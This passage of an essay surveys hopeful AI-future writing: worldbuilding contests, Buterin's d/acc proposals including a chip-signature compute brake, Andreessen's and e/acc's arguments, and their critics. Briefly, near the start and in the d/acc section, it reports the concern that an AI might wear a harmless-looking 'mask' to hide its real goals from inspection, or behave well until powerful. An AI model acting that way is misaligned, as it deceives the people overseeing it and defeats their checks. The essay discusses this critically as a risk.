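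The winner didn't assume that alignment was easy, since the plan begins with an AI that would kill everybody. But the plan depends on luck, because the AI's knowledge has to be readable and its predictions honest. In an appendix published separately in June 2022, the winner admitted that an AI might expect the inspection and build a harmless-looking "mask" to hide its real goals, and that there was no known way to prevent this. The winner still thought the method could help even if it exposed only some dangerous systems.

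The appendix also covers risks that the winner had thought it irresponsible to discuss in an entry for the public. In the entry, delegates from around the world agree on how to combine everybody's preferences after a week of relaxed discussion. The winner admits in the appendix that they didn't really expect this, but feared that predicting endless conflict might help to bring it about. Danaher similarly thinks that believing in success makes it more likely. But a reader who took the one-week timeline seriously would badly underestimate how long the negotiations might take, and most people who read the story will never see the appendix.

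A team from two Cambridge research centres won a second prize for "Meraki", which they summarise in CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In their imagined world, a network of AI systems called the Cores handles much of global administration from a supercomputer under Antarctica. A United Nations agency employs humans and AIs to make sure the central system takes account of many cultures' values. An AI created the agency shortly after the Cores arrived, so the agency can't be the reason the first Cores were safe. The team gives more credit to a vast increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s.

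More funding is a good condition for an optimist to state because governments and donors can provide it. How much the funding improves safety depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody can control.

In "Hall of Mirrors", a third-prize winner, DeepMind owns a quarantined AGI and allows it to compose music and write books on a few carefully chosen topics. Even the people who hear the music are screened and monitored. Less general AI does much of the world's work and traps people in separate media bubbles, while high computing costs and poor funding slow the development of AGI. The main author was Michael Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Imagine*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the winning worlds, he said the quarantine was necessary unless people could make thousands of years' worth of philosophical progress in twenty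 years.

Vassar thought the society in his story was more than 70% likely, and maybe more than 80%, to fall apart well before it reached the state he described. He had assumed several pieces of good luck, though he tried to avoid any with less than about a 10% chance. Because the probabilities of independent events multiply, three such pieces of luck with a 30% chance each would all happen less than 3% of the time.

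Vassar's best guess was that real AGI would develop much more slowly than in his story, and that humanity would survive for that reason. If it came even as fast as in the story, he thought it would be "extremely contrived" for people to handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. The contest required AGI by 2040, so his entry could not rely on the slower development that he thought would let humanity survive.

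### A finalist's confession

Wagner's own world, a finalist, depends on better government. Countries adopt prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, and liquid democracy, where voters can lend their vote to someone they trust. Both help governments make wiser decisions. Countries copy each other's reforms to keep up with their rivals' economic growth, and each reform makes the next one easier to pass. Governments then recognise the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan for developing it safely.

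After becoming a finalist, Wagner returned to the discussion of "easy mode" and admitted playing on it. The story made these reforms sound "effortless and inevitable", but Wagner considered them a long shot that would take a lot of hard work. Wagner hoped the story would inspire that work, and felt this made up for some of the unrealism.

Wagner's story includes the task of reforming a government but leaves out the effort, so a reader might learn what has to happen but not that anybody has to struggle for it. Romer's child who waits for presents could enjoy the story and still think that waiting is enough. This fault differs from the one in the original objection, because the commenter did not object to tasks, even very difficult ones.

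Wagner also found fewer utopias than expected. Many of the stories were surprisingly gloomy about large companies and climate change, yet many entrants didn't seem to realise that alignment was a difficult problem, even though they were asked directly how AGI had stayed safe. If Wagner was right, their optimism came less from choosing to assume that alignment was easy than from not knowing that it might be hard.

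### The contests of 2026

Foresight Institute offered $10,000 in its AI Futures Challenge 2026. Its *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* page invited people to "imagine a future where AI has gone right". Foresight's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future* explains that entrants first had to take a free course of about an hour and a half, made with the Future of Life Institute. The premise assumes more than the 2022 rules did, because "gone right" covers safety as well as the absence of a disaster so far. One of the four judging criteria asks for a world close enough to the present "that you could trace a path there". But Foresight offered separate prizes for the best visuals, technology, institution, transformed sector and most inspiring vision, and none for the best explanation of how AI had gone right.

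Entries can pass too quickly over the path to the future they describe. In the course's gallery, the summary of a world named "The Open Horizon Network" opens with a single clause saying that by 2035 the world "shifted completely away from centralized, profit-driven digital monopolies", a change that would take a generation.

The Future Vision XPRIZE had far more money, $3.5 million. Its founder, Peter Diamandis, wanted to counter the dystopias common in science fiction (Fortune, 2026). In XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, the organisers asked for a three-minute film or trailer with a "compelling, hopeful" vision of a future that technology makes possible, and a written treatment of up to 12 pages. The grand prize included $2.5 million to turn the idea into a feature film. XPRIZE (2026) named four judges in August, including the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the novelist Neal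 Stephenson, and scheduled the winner's announcement for 25 September. Film-makers could use the treatment to explain how people reached the good future, but the organisers don't ask for this in their announcement.

The Protopian Prize was for short stories of 500 to 6,000 words, with one $5,000 prize for stories about AI that serves the public and another for stories about democracy. "Protopian" is the writer Kevin Kelly's word for a future that improves gradually, and the organisers wanted futures that were "neither flawless nor catastrophic". *Seminar*, Metagov's launch announcement, asks for "actionable steps to get us there" and suggests that writers consider which laws, institutions or incentives would stop AI from taking people's jobs. In *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like*, Schroeder, one of the judges, asked for improvements that come from "concrete actions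 we know we can take".

| Contest | What entrants assume | Do they have to explain the path? | What the organisers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2022 | AGI by 2040, and no catastrophe or dystopia by 2045 | Yes, with a yearly timeline and answers about safety and arms races | A plausible world that people would like to live in |
| AI Futures Challenge, 2026 | AI has gone right | In part, since it should be possible to trace a path from the present | Imagination, grounded ambition, coherence and hopefulness |
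| Future Vision XPRIZE, 2026 | Technology makes a hopeful future possible | The announcement doesn't ask for it | A compelling, hopeful vision in a three-minute film |
| Protopian Prize, 2026 | Life becomes better, but not perfect | Yes, with steps that people could take | People who meet obstacles and make real changes |

The contest with by far the most prize money therefore required the least explanation from entrants. That matters because a successful feature film would reach many more people than the timelines and appendices from 2022.

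The Protopian Prize goes furthest towards answering the "easy mode" objection, since a writer who sticks to actions people already know how to take relies less on luck. This is possible partly because writers don't have to include AGI. In a story about a town that uses a publicly owned AI system to help run its clinics, the project needs money, votes and patient officials, but the author can leave open whether anyone will ever control an AI much smarter than humans.

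## What does defensive acceleration (d/acc) require?

Defensive acceleration (d/acc) means speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help someone attack them. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin of the blockchain network Ethereum proposed d/acc as a path to a good future in a 10,000-word essay, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto. One of Foresight Institute's scenarios for 2035 is based on d/acc.

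### The case for speeding up defence

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) starts with the benefits of technology. Both world wars and the Spanish flu are visible on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh them. Buterin concludes that even a ten-year delay to progress would be extremely harmful. New technology has often fixed problems that older technology caused, though not automatically. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because climate worries led companies and governments to fund decades of research.

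Buterin makes an exception to his optimism about technology for AI. Earlier inventions changed how people lived, but he sees AI as a new kind of mind that could overtake human ones. A superintelligent AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and protect itself, and might kill people who got in the way. He calls this speculative, but thinks the arguments have survived enough scrutiny to be worth some worry. Even if people survived, he fears they would end up as the AI's pets. AI could also help dictators watch everybody, which they have never been able to do, and replace the obedient soldiers they have always needed.

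Many plans for avoiding these dangers give a small group enormous power and hope that it behaves well. Buterin distrusts such plans and looks instead at whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Switzerland can leave so much to its cantons and voters partly because its mountains make it hard to invade, whereas the open Eurasian steppe produced centralized, authoritarian government. Technology can provide some of the same protection as mountains. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy while hunting hackers if computers are hard to hack, and less reason to punish people for spreading a disease if vaccines arrive quickly.

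Most of the essay is about what to build. In biology, Buterin wants better air filters, ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, and wastewater monitoring for new germs. He hopes people everywhere could have vaccines made to open designs within a month of a pandemic starting. For physical defence, he values sturdy infrastructure above missile shields, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. Cyber defence includes secure chips in phones and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove, for example, their citizenship without revealing who they are. Information defence is for cases where people disagree about who the attacker is. His main example is Community Notes, which adds a corrective note to a post on X when users from across the political spectrum approve the note.

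### Four conditions and a piece of luck

Buterin's argument depends on four conditions, though he doesn't list them in one place. People must be able to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, the protective ones must arrive first and be hard for attackers to use, and power must stay dispersed.

The physicist Michael Nielsen admired the essay but doubted that people could sort technologies into defensive and offensive ones. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. A group can also kill people by withholding a vaccine, though nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Buterin had expected this objection and compared "defense" to "freedom", which is a useful idea even though people argue about what it means. A rough distinction is enough for a donor choosing between air filters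 and research that makes viruses deadlier, but it helps much less with AI, which can be used for both defense and offense.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack as well as a nation state. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to secure their software. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Mythos helped defenders first because Anthropic kept it from everyone else, so in this case defence depended on holding a technology back.

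Protective technologies will arrive first only if somebody pays for them. Safety is often a public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and markets supply too little of such goods. Nielsen says the makers of COVID vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin hoped that d/acc would appeal to developers because it gives them profitable things to build, whereas the AI safety movement mostly tells them to stop. Nielsen replied that this was largely an appeal to developers' values, and that Buterin hadn't explained how to change the market. Timing is also a problem, because people had years to react to smog and the ozone hole but might not have years to react to a superintelligent AI.

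Buterin's experience suggests that power stays dispersed only with constant effort. One program, Prysm, used to run more than 70% of Ethereum's network, and the community had to work to get its share below 45%. He expects dispersal to be harder with AI, because a system that can improve itself might pull ahead of its rivals very quickly. Nielsen is more pessimistic. Nielsen argues that although anybody can in theory rewrite an open-source web browser, only a tiny fraction of people can actually do it, so power stays with the toolmakers.

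The evidence that people want power to be dispersed is stronger than the evidence that they can keep it that way. In all nine online polls that Buterin ran, most respondents would rather delay advanced AI by a decade than let a single group monopolise it. But as Nielsen points out, Buterin's followers tend to like alternatives to central control.

Nielsen worries most that "recipes for ruin" may exist, meaning technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivially easy to make once somebody knew how. If there are none, he finds d/acc very sensible. If there are some, he calls it a good start, but thinks people's only real protection would be never to discover them. Whether d/acc is enough therefore depends on a fact about the world that nobody can choose, much as hopes about AI depend on how difficult alignment is. More air filters and safer phones would be worth having in either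 case, but they would not make d/acc sufficient if such recipes exist.

### Adding a brake

Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), addressed the criticism he found most compelling. AI safety advocates had told him that building defences would be a fine plan if people had half a century. They argued that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that, so people also had to "slow down the bad". Buterin admitted that his first essay had made only vague appeals not to build risky kinds of superintelligence.

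Slowing AI development would give people more time to build defences. Suppose that adequate defences would take ten years at the ordinary pace, and superintelligence is six years away. Builders would have to save four years by working faster. A two-year pause would reduce that to two years. Buterin thinks a pause could help more than its length suggests, because people in "wartime mode" might do as much in a year as they would in a century of complacency.

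Buterin's milder proposal is legal liability. He would start with the people who use AI, since they decide what it does, and their fear of lawsuits would give developers a reason to make controllable tools. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would accept making the companies that develop and host models liable too. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and causes a disaster, which would give a power company, for example, a strong reason to improve its security. But liability cannot deter anyone who is above the law, such as a military, which Buterin thinks is the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster.

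If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop running unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Because the same signatures would cover every device, any of the three bodies could stop all the machines by refusing to sign, but none could switch off a rival's machines and keep its own running. This fits Buterin's wish to limit everyone equally and makes it harder for a government to exempt its army.

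These proposals add further preconditions to d/acc. Manufacturers would have to put the controls into industrial chips before a crisis, and rival countries would have to agree on who signs. Somebody would also have to recognise the warning signs, which may be hard if dangerous systems behave well until they are very powerful. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because anything a supercomputer can do today will probably run on a laptop five years later, so defences would have to be ready by then.

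Buterin is also sceptical that slowing down can work for long, since whoever cheats gets ahead. Nielsen is as uneasy as Buterin about slowing technology in general, but thinks people are quite good at giving up particular dangerous products, even very profitable ones. His examples include asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These precedents are encouraging, but no country expected asbestos to give it a military advantage.

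The follow-up essay partly answers Nielsen's question about money. Buterin's earlier schemes let many small donors direct a shared fund, but they tended to become popularity contests. People are also bad at judging a project's value to humanity. In one famous study, they offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. In Buterin's newer scheme, "deep funding", jurors instead compare how much two projects contributed to a third. AI models estimate the comparisons that jurors had no time to make, and the jurors' answers determine which models are used. This might distribute money more wisely, but the scheme still needs funders.

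### The older principle

Adding a brake brought d/acc closer to the idea it grew out of, differential technological development. Nick Bostrom's original 2002 proposal was to both slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues restated the idea in 2022, with an emphasis on the order in which technologies arrive. In 2023, Buterin described d/acc as "a re-branding" of this principle with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

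That emphasis rules out some plans. A world government that monitored every laboratory could satisfy Bostrom's principle if it slowed the right technologies, but it would fail Buterin's because people would have no defence against the government. Buterin's version is therefore stricter than the original and may be harder to achieve.

### Buterin's position in 2026

This disagreement about power sharpened in late November 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the idea that people who think their AI company is endangering the world should resign and warn the public. Alexander wanted to keep open what he called plan C, in which companies that take alignment seriously would race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safe, and release it just before their rivals caught up.

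Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that this is equivalent to openly trying to dominate. He judges a strategy by whether the world would be better if everybody used it, and any company can decide that it is the good one. He claims only "medium confidence" in his views. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he also doubts that safety commitments would survive intense competition, and fears that several companies following plan C would start an arms race. His alternative combines widely distributed defences with cryptographic checks, international oversight and public access to models. He argues that models anyone can download would reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and spread defensive tools.

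Alexander's and Buterin's views are closer than this suggests. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander said his first choice was a pause that everyone, including governments, agreed to, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He and Buterin differ mainly on what those companies should do if nobody agrees to pause.

The strongest evidence against Buterin is Project Glasswing. Anthropic could give defenders a head start only because attackers had nothing as good. If the model had been free to download, both would have got it on the same day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, similarly warns that some new AI abilities could be terrifying, especially if closed American companies had no large lead. Buterin holds that people shouldn't have to depend on the leading company being well-intentioned. These points could both be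 right, in which case two of d/acc's conditions conflict, because spreading the most capable models also spreads the means of attack. Public access would then be safe only where defence was already strong, and so far nobody has shown that it is.

### What people kept of the label

Few people who use the name "d/acc" include all these conditions, and they omit different ones. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reported on the 2023 essay and said Buterin wanted both to speed up safety and to slow potentially risky technologies. This made his call to slow them sound firmer than it was at the time.

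Start-up founders are better placed to speed up technology than to restrain it. In 2024 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed Buterin on its podcast and told listeners about a "def/acc" programme at Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies. Unlike "d/acc", that name refers only to defence and not also to decentralisation. Such a programme can help founders build protective products, but it can't hold back other people's dangerous ones.

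Ethereum's developers and users have tended to keep d/acc's emphasis on decentralisation. A one-day summit at their Devcon conference in November 2024 covered d/acc subjects from biodefence to longevity. The summary of *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) lists defensive technology and faster "differential" progress among its themes, but does not mention restraining dangerous technology. Another talk there, *d/acc-eth* (Tuzun, 2024), applied the label to existential risks facing Ethereum, where much less is at stake than humanity's future.

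Some people even dropped defence from d/acc. In January 2025, Buterin complained that certain supporters of decentralised acceleration called themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". The next day, ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) explained the term as "decentralized acceleration". That definition mentions neither defence nor restraint, although the article went on to report his proposals for liability and a pause.

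After Ethereum's Devconnect gathering in Argentina in November 2025, the wallet company imToken told its customers that d/acc is "not about hitting the brakes" but about accelerating in another direction. This reasonably describes Buterin's 2023 essay, but it is hard to reconcile with his follow-up, which had explained how to switch off up to 99% of the world's computing power.

Some leaders of AI companies have also asked for a way to slow AI development. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement whose signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories said that AI could bring a dramatically better future, but that this was not guaranteed, and that society might need "the option to buy time" for security and oversight. They added that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

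## Why do some advocates promise benefits without conditions?

Marc Andreessen sees no need for an option to buy time. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z, he wrote that AI could improve everything people care about and that spreading it was a moral obligation. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) made a similar case for technology in general and listed "existential risk" and "risk management" among the slogans of a campaign against progress. The firm still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued a podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

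Effective accelerationism is slightly older. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Jezos argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours matter that gets better at capturing energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are products of this tendency. He thinks people should have faith in the process and speed it up.

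Andreessen does include one condition. He writes in both texts that AI will bring benefits "if we let it", so the benefits depend on nobody blocking it. He and his allies have five main arguments for leaving out other conditions.

### People have feared new technology before

Electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off what Andreessen calls a moral panic, and each turned out to be very useful. He accepts that many technologies also did harm and that a panic may contain a legitimate concern, but he argues that panic makes the concern harder to deal with.

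Andreessen's best example is jobs. People feared outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. He blames these fears on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work for people and machines to share. When machines make goods cheaper, customers can spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to make.

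This history is real, but people also built high schools and passed labour laws rather than just waiting for their fears to pass. In August 2026 the investor David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting "a DMV for AI", after the American agencies that license drivers. Fortune (2026) pointed out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The car, one of Andreessen's own examples, succeeded with DMVs in place, so its success is much stronger evidence for regulated cars than for unregulated ones.

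Andreessen also cites the Aral Sea, which the Soviet Union ruined, to show that communism is worse for nature than capitalism. Soviet engineers had plenty of technology, so he is treating good institutions as a precondition for technology's benefits, though he doesn't call them one.

Nuclear power supports Andreessen's case better. President Nixon wanted 1,000 American reactors by 2000, and the country built only a fraction of them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe. Reactors were also expensive, but if he is even partly right, a badly chosen condition can deprive people of most of a technology's benefit. That is a good reason to choose conditions carefully, but it doesn't show that reactors needed none.

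The record may not apply to AI anyway, because cars and radios don't act on their own. Andreessen replies that AI is "math" and "code" that people own and control, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*, reports that Amodei saw no immediate danger to humanity but still objected to this reasoning. He was right to object, because "math" describes what a program consists of, not what it can do. A chess program, for example, isn't alive but still beats people who are trying to stop it.

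Jezos expects intelligence to move beyond biology, and writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Andreessen names him first among the manifesto's "patron saints" but compares AI to a toaster, and these two views of AI can't both be right. If Jezos is right, the history of radio is a poor guide to the effects of AI.

Even taken at face value, the record of past technologies leaves some risk. Suppose a hundred major technologies have arrived and none has destroyed civilisation. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance that the next one will at 1/(100 + 2), or about 1%. The rule is crude, and the record is also biased, because nobody would be left to record a technology that had killed everyone.

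### Delay costs lives

If AI can cure diseases and prevent car crashes, people will die while they wait for it. Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in medicine, and raised the possibility that AI might also end lives.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* gives a calmer version of the argument. It supports faster AI because it could bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. It adds that outside debates about AI, hardly anyone is asked to justify a decision by its effects over billions of years.

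Both versions still need a probability of success. Suppose that AI will either end all deaths or kill everybody, which makes the benefits about as large as they could be. Roughly 60 million people die each year, out of about 8 billion. If p is the chance of the good outcome, a year's delay costs about p × 60 million lives. If people use the year to raise that chance by Δ, they save about Δ × 8 billion. The delay saves more lives than it costs when

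Δ > p × 60 million / 8 billion = 0.0075p.

With a 10% risk of disaster, p is 0.9, and a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk by about 0.7 of a percentage point, or a fifteenth of the total. With the 1% risk from Laplace's rule, the year would have to remove about three quarters of the risk, which would be hard to achieve. This calculation counts only people alive today, so the problem remains even if we ignore the distant future.

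Andreessen thinks the danger from AI is imaginary, so in his view delay does nothing for safety and only postpones the benefits. His charge that slowing AI is a form of murder therefore depends on his argument that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. People who want a pause, in turn, have to explain how the extra time would make AI safer.

### A condition gives somebody a veto

In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a March 2023 conversation with Andreessen, Jezos recalled that e/acc's founders had bonded over mocking AI safety and the "hall monitors" who want to control other people's lives. Andreessen supports this dislike with an economic argument. He says reform movements contain "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the reform, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it, as smugglers did from Prohibition. He thinks the Bootleggers usually win. His example is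 the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the same banks are now much larger.

Some advocates think that saying "AI will do great good once it is safe" invites regulators and large companies to decide when it is safe. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted to shape the rules in its own favour (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei has since proposed that the US government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares regulatory capture to drug companies designing the approval process for their generic competitors.

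Regulatory capture does happen, and readers have reason to be suspicious when a leading company proposes rules for its own market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower one. But Karpf's conclusion is the opposite of Sacks's. He thinks regulation shapes what markets reward, and that a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes.

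Amodei answers, in an August 2026 post archived at The Code, that everything depends on what the rules are. He compares fair institutions to courts, which can feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. Suspicion about motives doesn't settle the matter, since Andreessen also has money at stake as an investor in AI start-ups.

The veto argument is about who should enforce a condition, which is separate from whether the condition is true. How hard alignment is doesn't depend on who calls it hard. An advocate could write that the benefits depend on solving alignment and also that no government should decide when somebody has solved it. Andreessen's worry about vetoes is therefore no reason to leave out the condition.

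### Markets will meet the conditions

Andreessen agrees that AI should reach everybody, but doesn't think anyone has to plan for it. He argues that a company makes the most money by selling to the largest possible market, so it keeps cutting prices until most people can afford the product. He cites Tesla, which used the profits from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that about 98% of the value a technology produces goes to people other than its creators.

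Jezos adds an argument from evolution. According to Fisher's theorem in biology, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose half the companies in an economy grow by 2% a year and half by 6%. The average is 4% and the variance is 0.02², or 0.0004, so average growth will rise by about 0.04 of a percentage point over the next year as the faster companies become a larger share of the economy. If every company grew by 4%, selection would not raise the average. Jezos concludes that regulators slow progress by making companies more alike. He also doubts that regulators could predict the effects of their rules, because economies are chaotic and officials see only part of them.

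The theorem applies whether companies grow faster by making better products or by dumping their costs on other people. Selection favours them either way, so "fitter" doesn't mean better for humanity. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* suggested that the real dispute is whether markets have "inherently aligning behavior". The commenter also reported that Jezos doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. The lower value would make extinction bad, but it isn't a reason to think extinction won't happen.

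Markets are good at spreading cheap products but worse at ensuring safety, because prices leave out harm to people who are neither buying nor selling, as happens with carbon emissions. A company has some reason to create benefits even if it keeps only 2% of them, but it would spend far too little on preventing accidents if it bore only 2% of the damage.

Some people inside the market share this concern. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to help create international tools for slowing AI. According to a note by Willison (2026), they worried about intense competition combined with AI that automates AI research. On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that making "personal superintelligence" widely available would guard against control by a few companies and governments.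 Wide access could well prevent a monopoly, but it would not make a misaligned model safe.

To deal with criminals and terrorists who use AI, Andreessen relies on existing laws, which already prohibit crimes such as stealing from a bank, and on AI as a defence. He also wants "major efforts" to use AI for cyberdefence and biological defence, which sounds much like d/acc. Somebody has to make those efforts before attackers succeed, which is a condition that the market alone may not meet.

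### Confidence makes itself true

The manifesto ends with the physicist David Deutsch's view that people have a duty to be optimistic. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing an interview with Verdon, argues that societies tend to work towards the stories they tell. He says that inspiring science fiction came before the space and digital ages, and that attitudes to technology soured when the stories did. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, interviewer James Pethokoukis also says that what people believe about technology matters. A list of conditions might therefore do harm by discouraging the people who could meet them.

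Lonsdale dates the inspiring fiction to fifty years ago. Since e/acc began in 2022, that means 1972 at the earliest, three years after the first moon landing. Even if he had dated the fiction earlier, rockets and stories may have inspired each other equally.

Confidence may lead more people to attempt a task, but they also need to know what the task is. The manifesto may inspire an investor to fund a faster model, but nothing in it would inspire the same investor to fund alignment research. Deutsch is optimistic because he thinks the future is open and everybody is responsible for it, which is closer to Romer's example of a child planning to build a treehouse than to a promise of benefits.

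### Denying a condition and leaving it out

Andreessen denies that AI's benefits depend on alignment, in the sense of stopping AI from killing people. New evidence about how difficult alignment is won't change his mind until somebody persuades him that a machine can pursue a goal its owners don't share. He accepts that misuse is a real danger but thinks current law and defensive AI can handle it, so a critic has to argue with him about whether they can.

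Other advocates accept a condition but leave it out for effect. They are hard to identify because they write the same things as people who deny the condition. Andreessen told an interviewer that he wrote the 2023 essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). He was clearly trying to change the mood, but there is no sign that he privately believes in the conditions he omits.

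Noah Smith believes the benefits of technology depend on conditions, but he saw a use for a manifesto that left them out. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, he called it an "uncompromising blast" of the enthusiasm people needed after the gloomy 2010s, then explained his own, more active optimism later in the post. This approach works for readers who continue past the praise to his own view.

An accelerationist can write a catchy slogan without leaving out the conditions. The ten-word subtitle of Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", is as catchy as anything in the manifesto, even though it makes speed conditional on a slow, smooth pace.

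### Altman's first step

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, does state conditions. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that the best path "might be something like" solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available without concentrating it in any person, company or country. He defines alignment as a robust guarantee that AI will act on what people collectively want over the long term. Social media feeds don't meet this definition because they exploit people's short-term preferences.

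But in the 21 paragraphs before this plan, Altman says that the takeoff has started and that the 2030s will bring wildly abundant intelligence and energy. With these (and good governance, which he adds in brackets), he says people can theoretically have anything else. An early paragraph does warn that a small misalignment could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use a system. After the plan, he says that most of the path ahead is now lit and that "intelligence too cheap to meter" is well within grasp. The phrase goes back to a 1954 promise about nuclear electricity, which is still metered.

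Altman never says what should happen if alignment isn't solved. He also says alignment should come first, which conflicts with his opening claim that the takeoff is already under way. A reader could reasonably conclude that he expects the industry to solve alignment in time.

Some readers missed it altogether. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says nearly 600,000 people had read the post, and that its central thesis seems to be that AI is "all upside". This reading is unfair to the post but understandable given the post's proportions. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts, but objected that he was reassuring people when the default outcome is not fine.

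Altman's later conduct is just as mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 he said he was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about what comes after superintelligence. Within days, according to Axios, he told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition for a way to slow AI down.

### Critics of both camps

Some critics think that boosters and people who fear extinction make the same mistake of taking for granted that extremely powerful AI is just around the corner. Molly White makes this argument in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, and another blog quotes the passage with approval in a post of the same title. White treats effective altruism and e/acc as a thin philosophical cover for Silicon Valley's usual impulses. On this view, talk of AI curing diseases or turning everything into paperclips distracts people from underpaid workers, biased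 algorithms and artists losing their rights.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue similarly in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They ask what a system automates, how it has been tested, and who gains or loses from its use. For them, the condition missing from a claim like "AI will transform medicine" would be evidence that a particular product does a particular job well, without exploiting the people whose work went into it.

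The claim that powerful AI is mostly hype has become harder to defend. By June 2026, Amodei could cite Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that AI's power and risks were undeniable, and he argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. But White's list of harms doesn't depend on AI being weak, because a very capable system can still be biased and its makers can still underpay people.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter a great deal. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it to electricity and rejects both utopian and dystopian pictures of it as a separate, superintelligent species. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they rearranged their buildings and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore say that most promises about AI leave out how slowly people adopt new technology. A model might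 design a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to test it on patients, and hospitals would have to learn when to use it. Andreessen has noticed the same slowness in health care, education and housing, and blames government for it. Red tape surely causes some of the delay, but people also need time to find out whether a new thing works.

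## What happened to the warnings about molecular nanotechnology when governments began to fund it?

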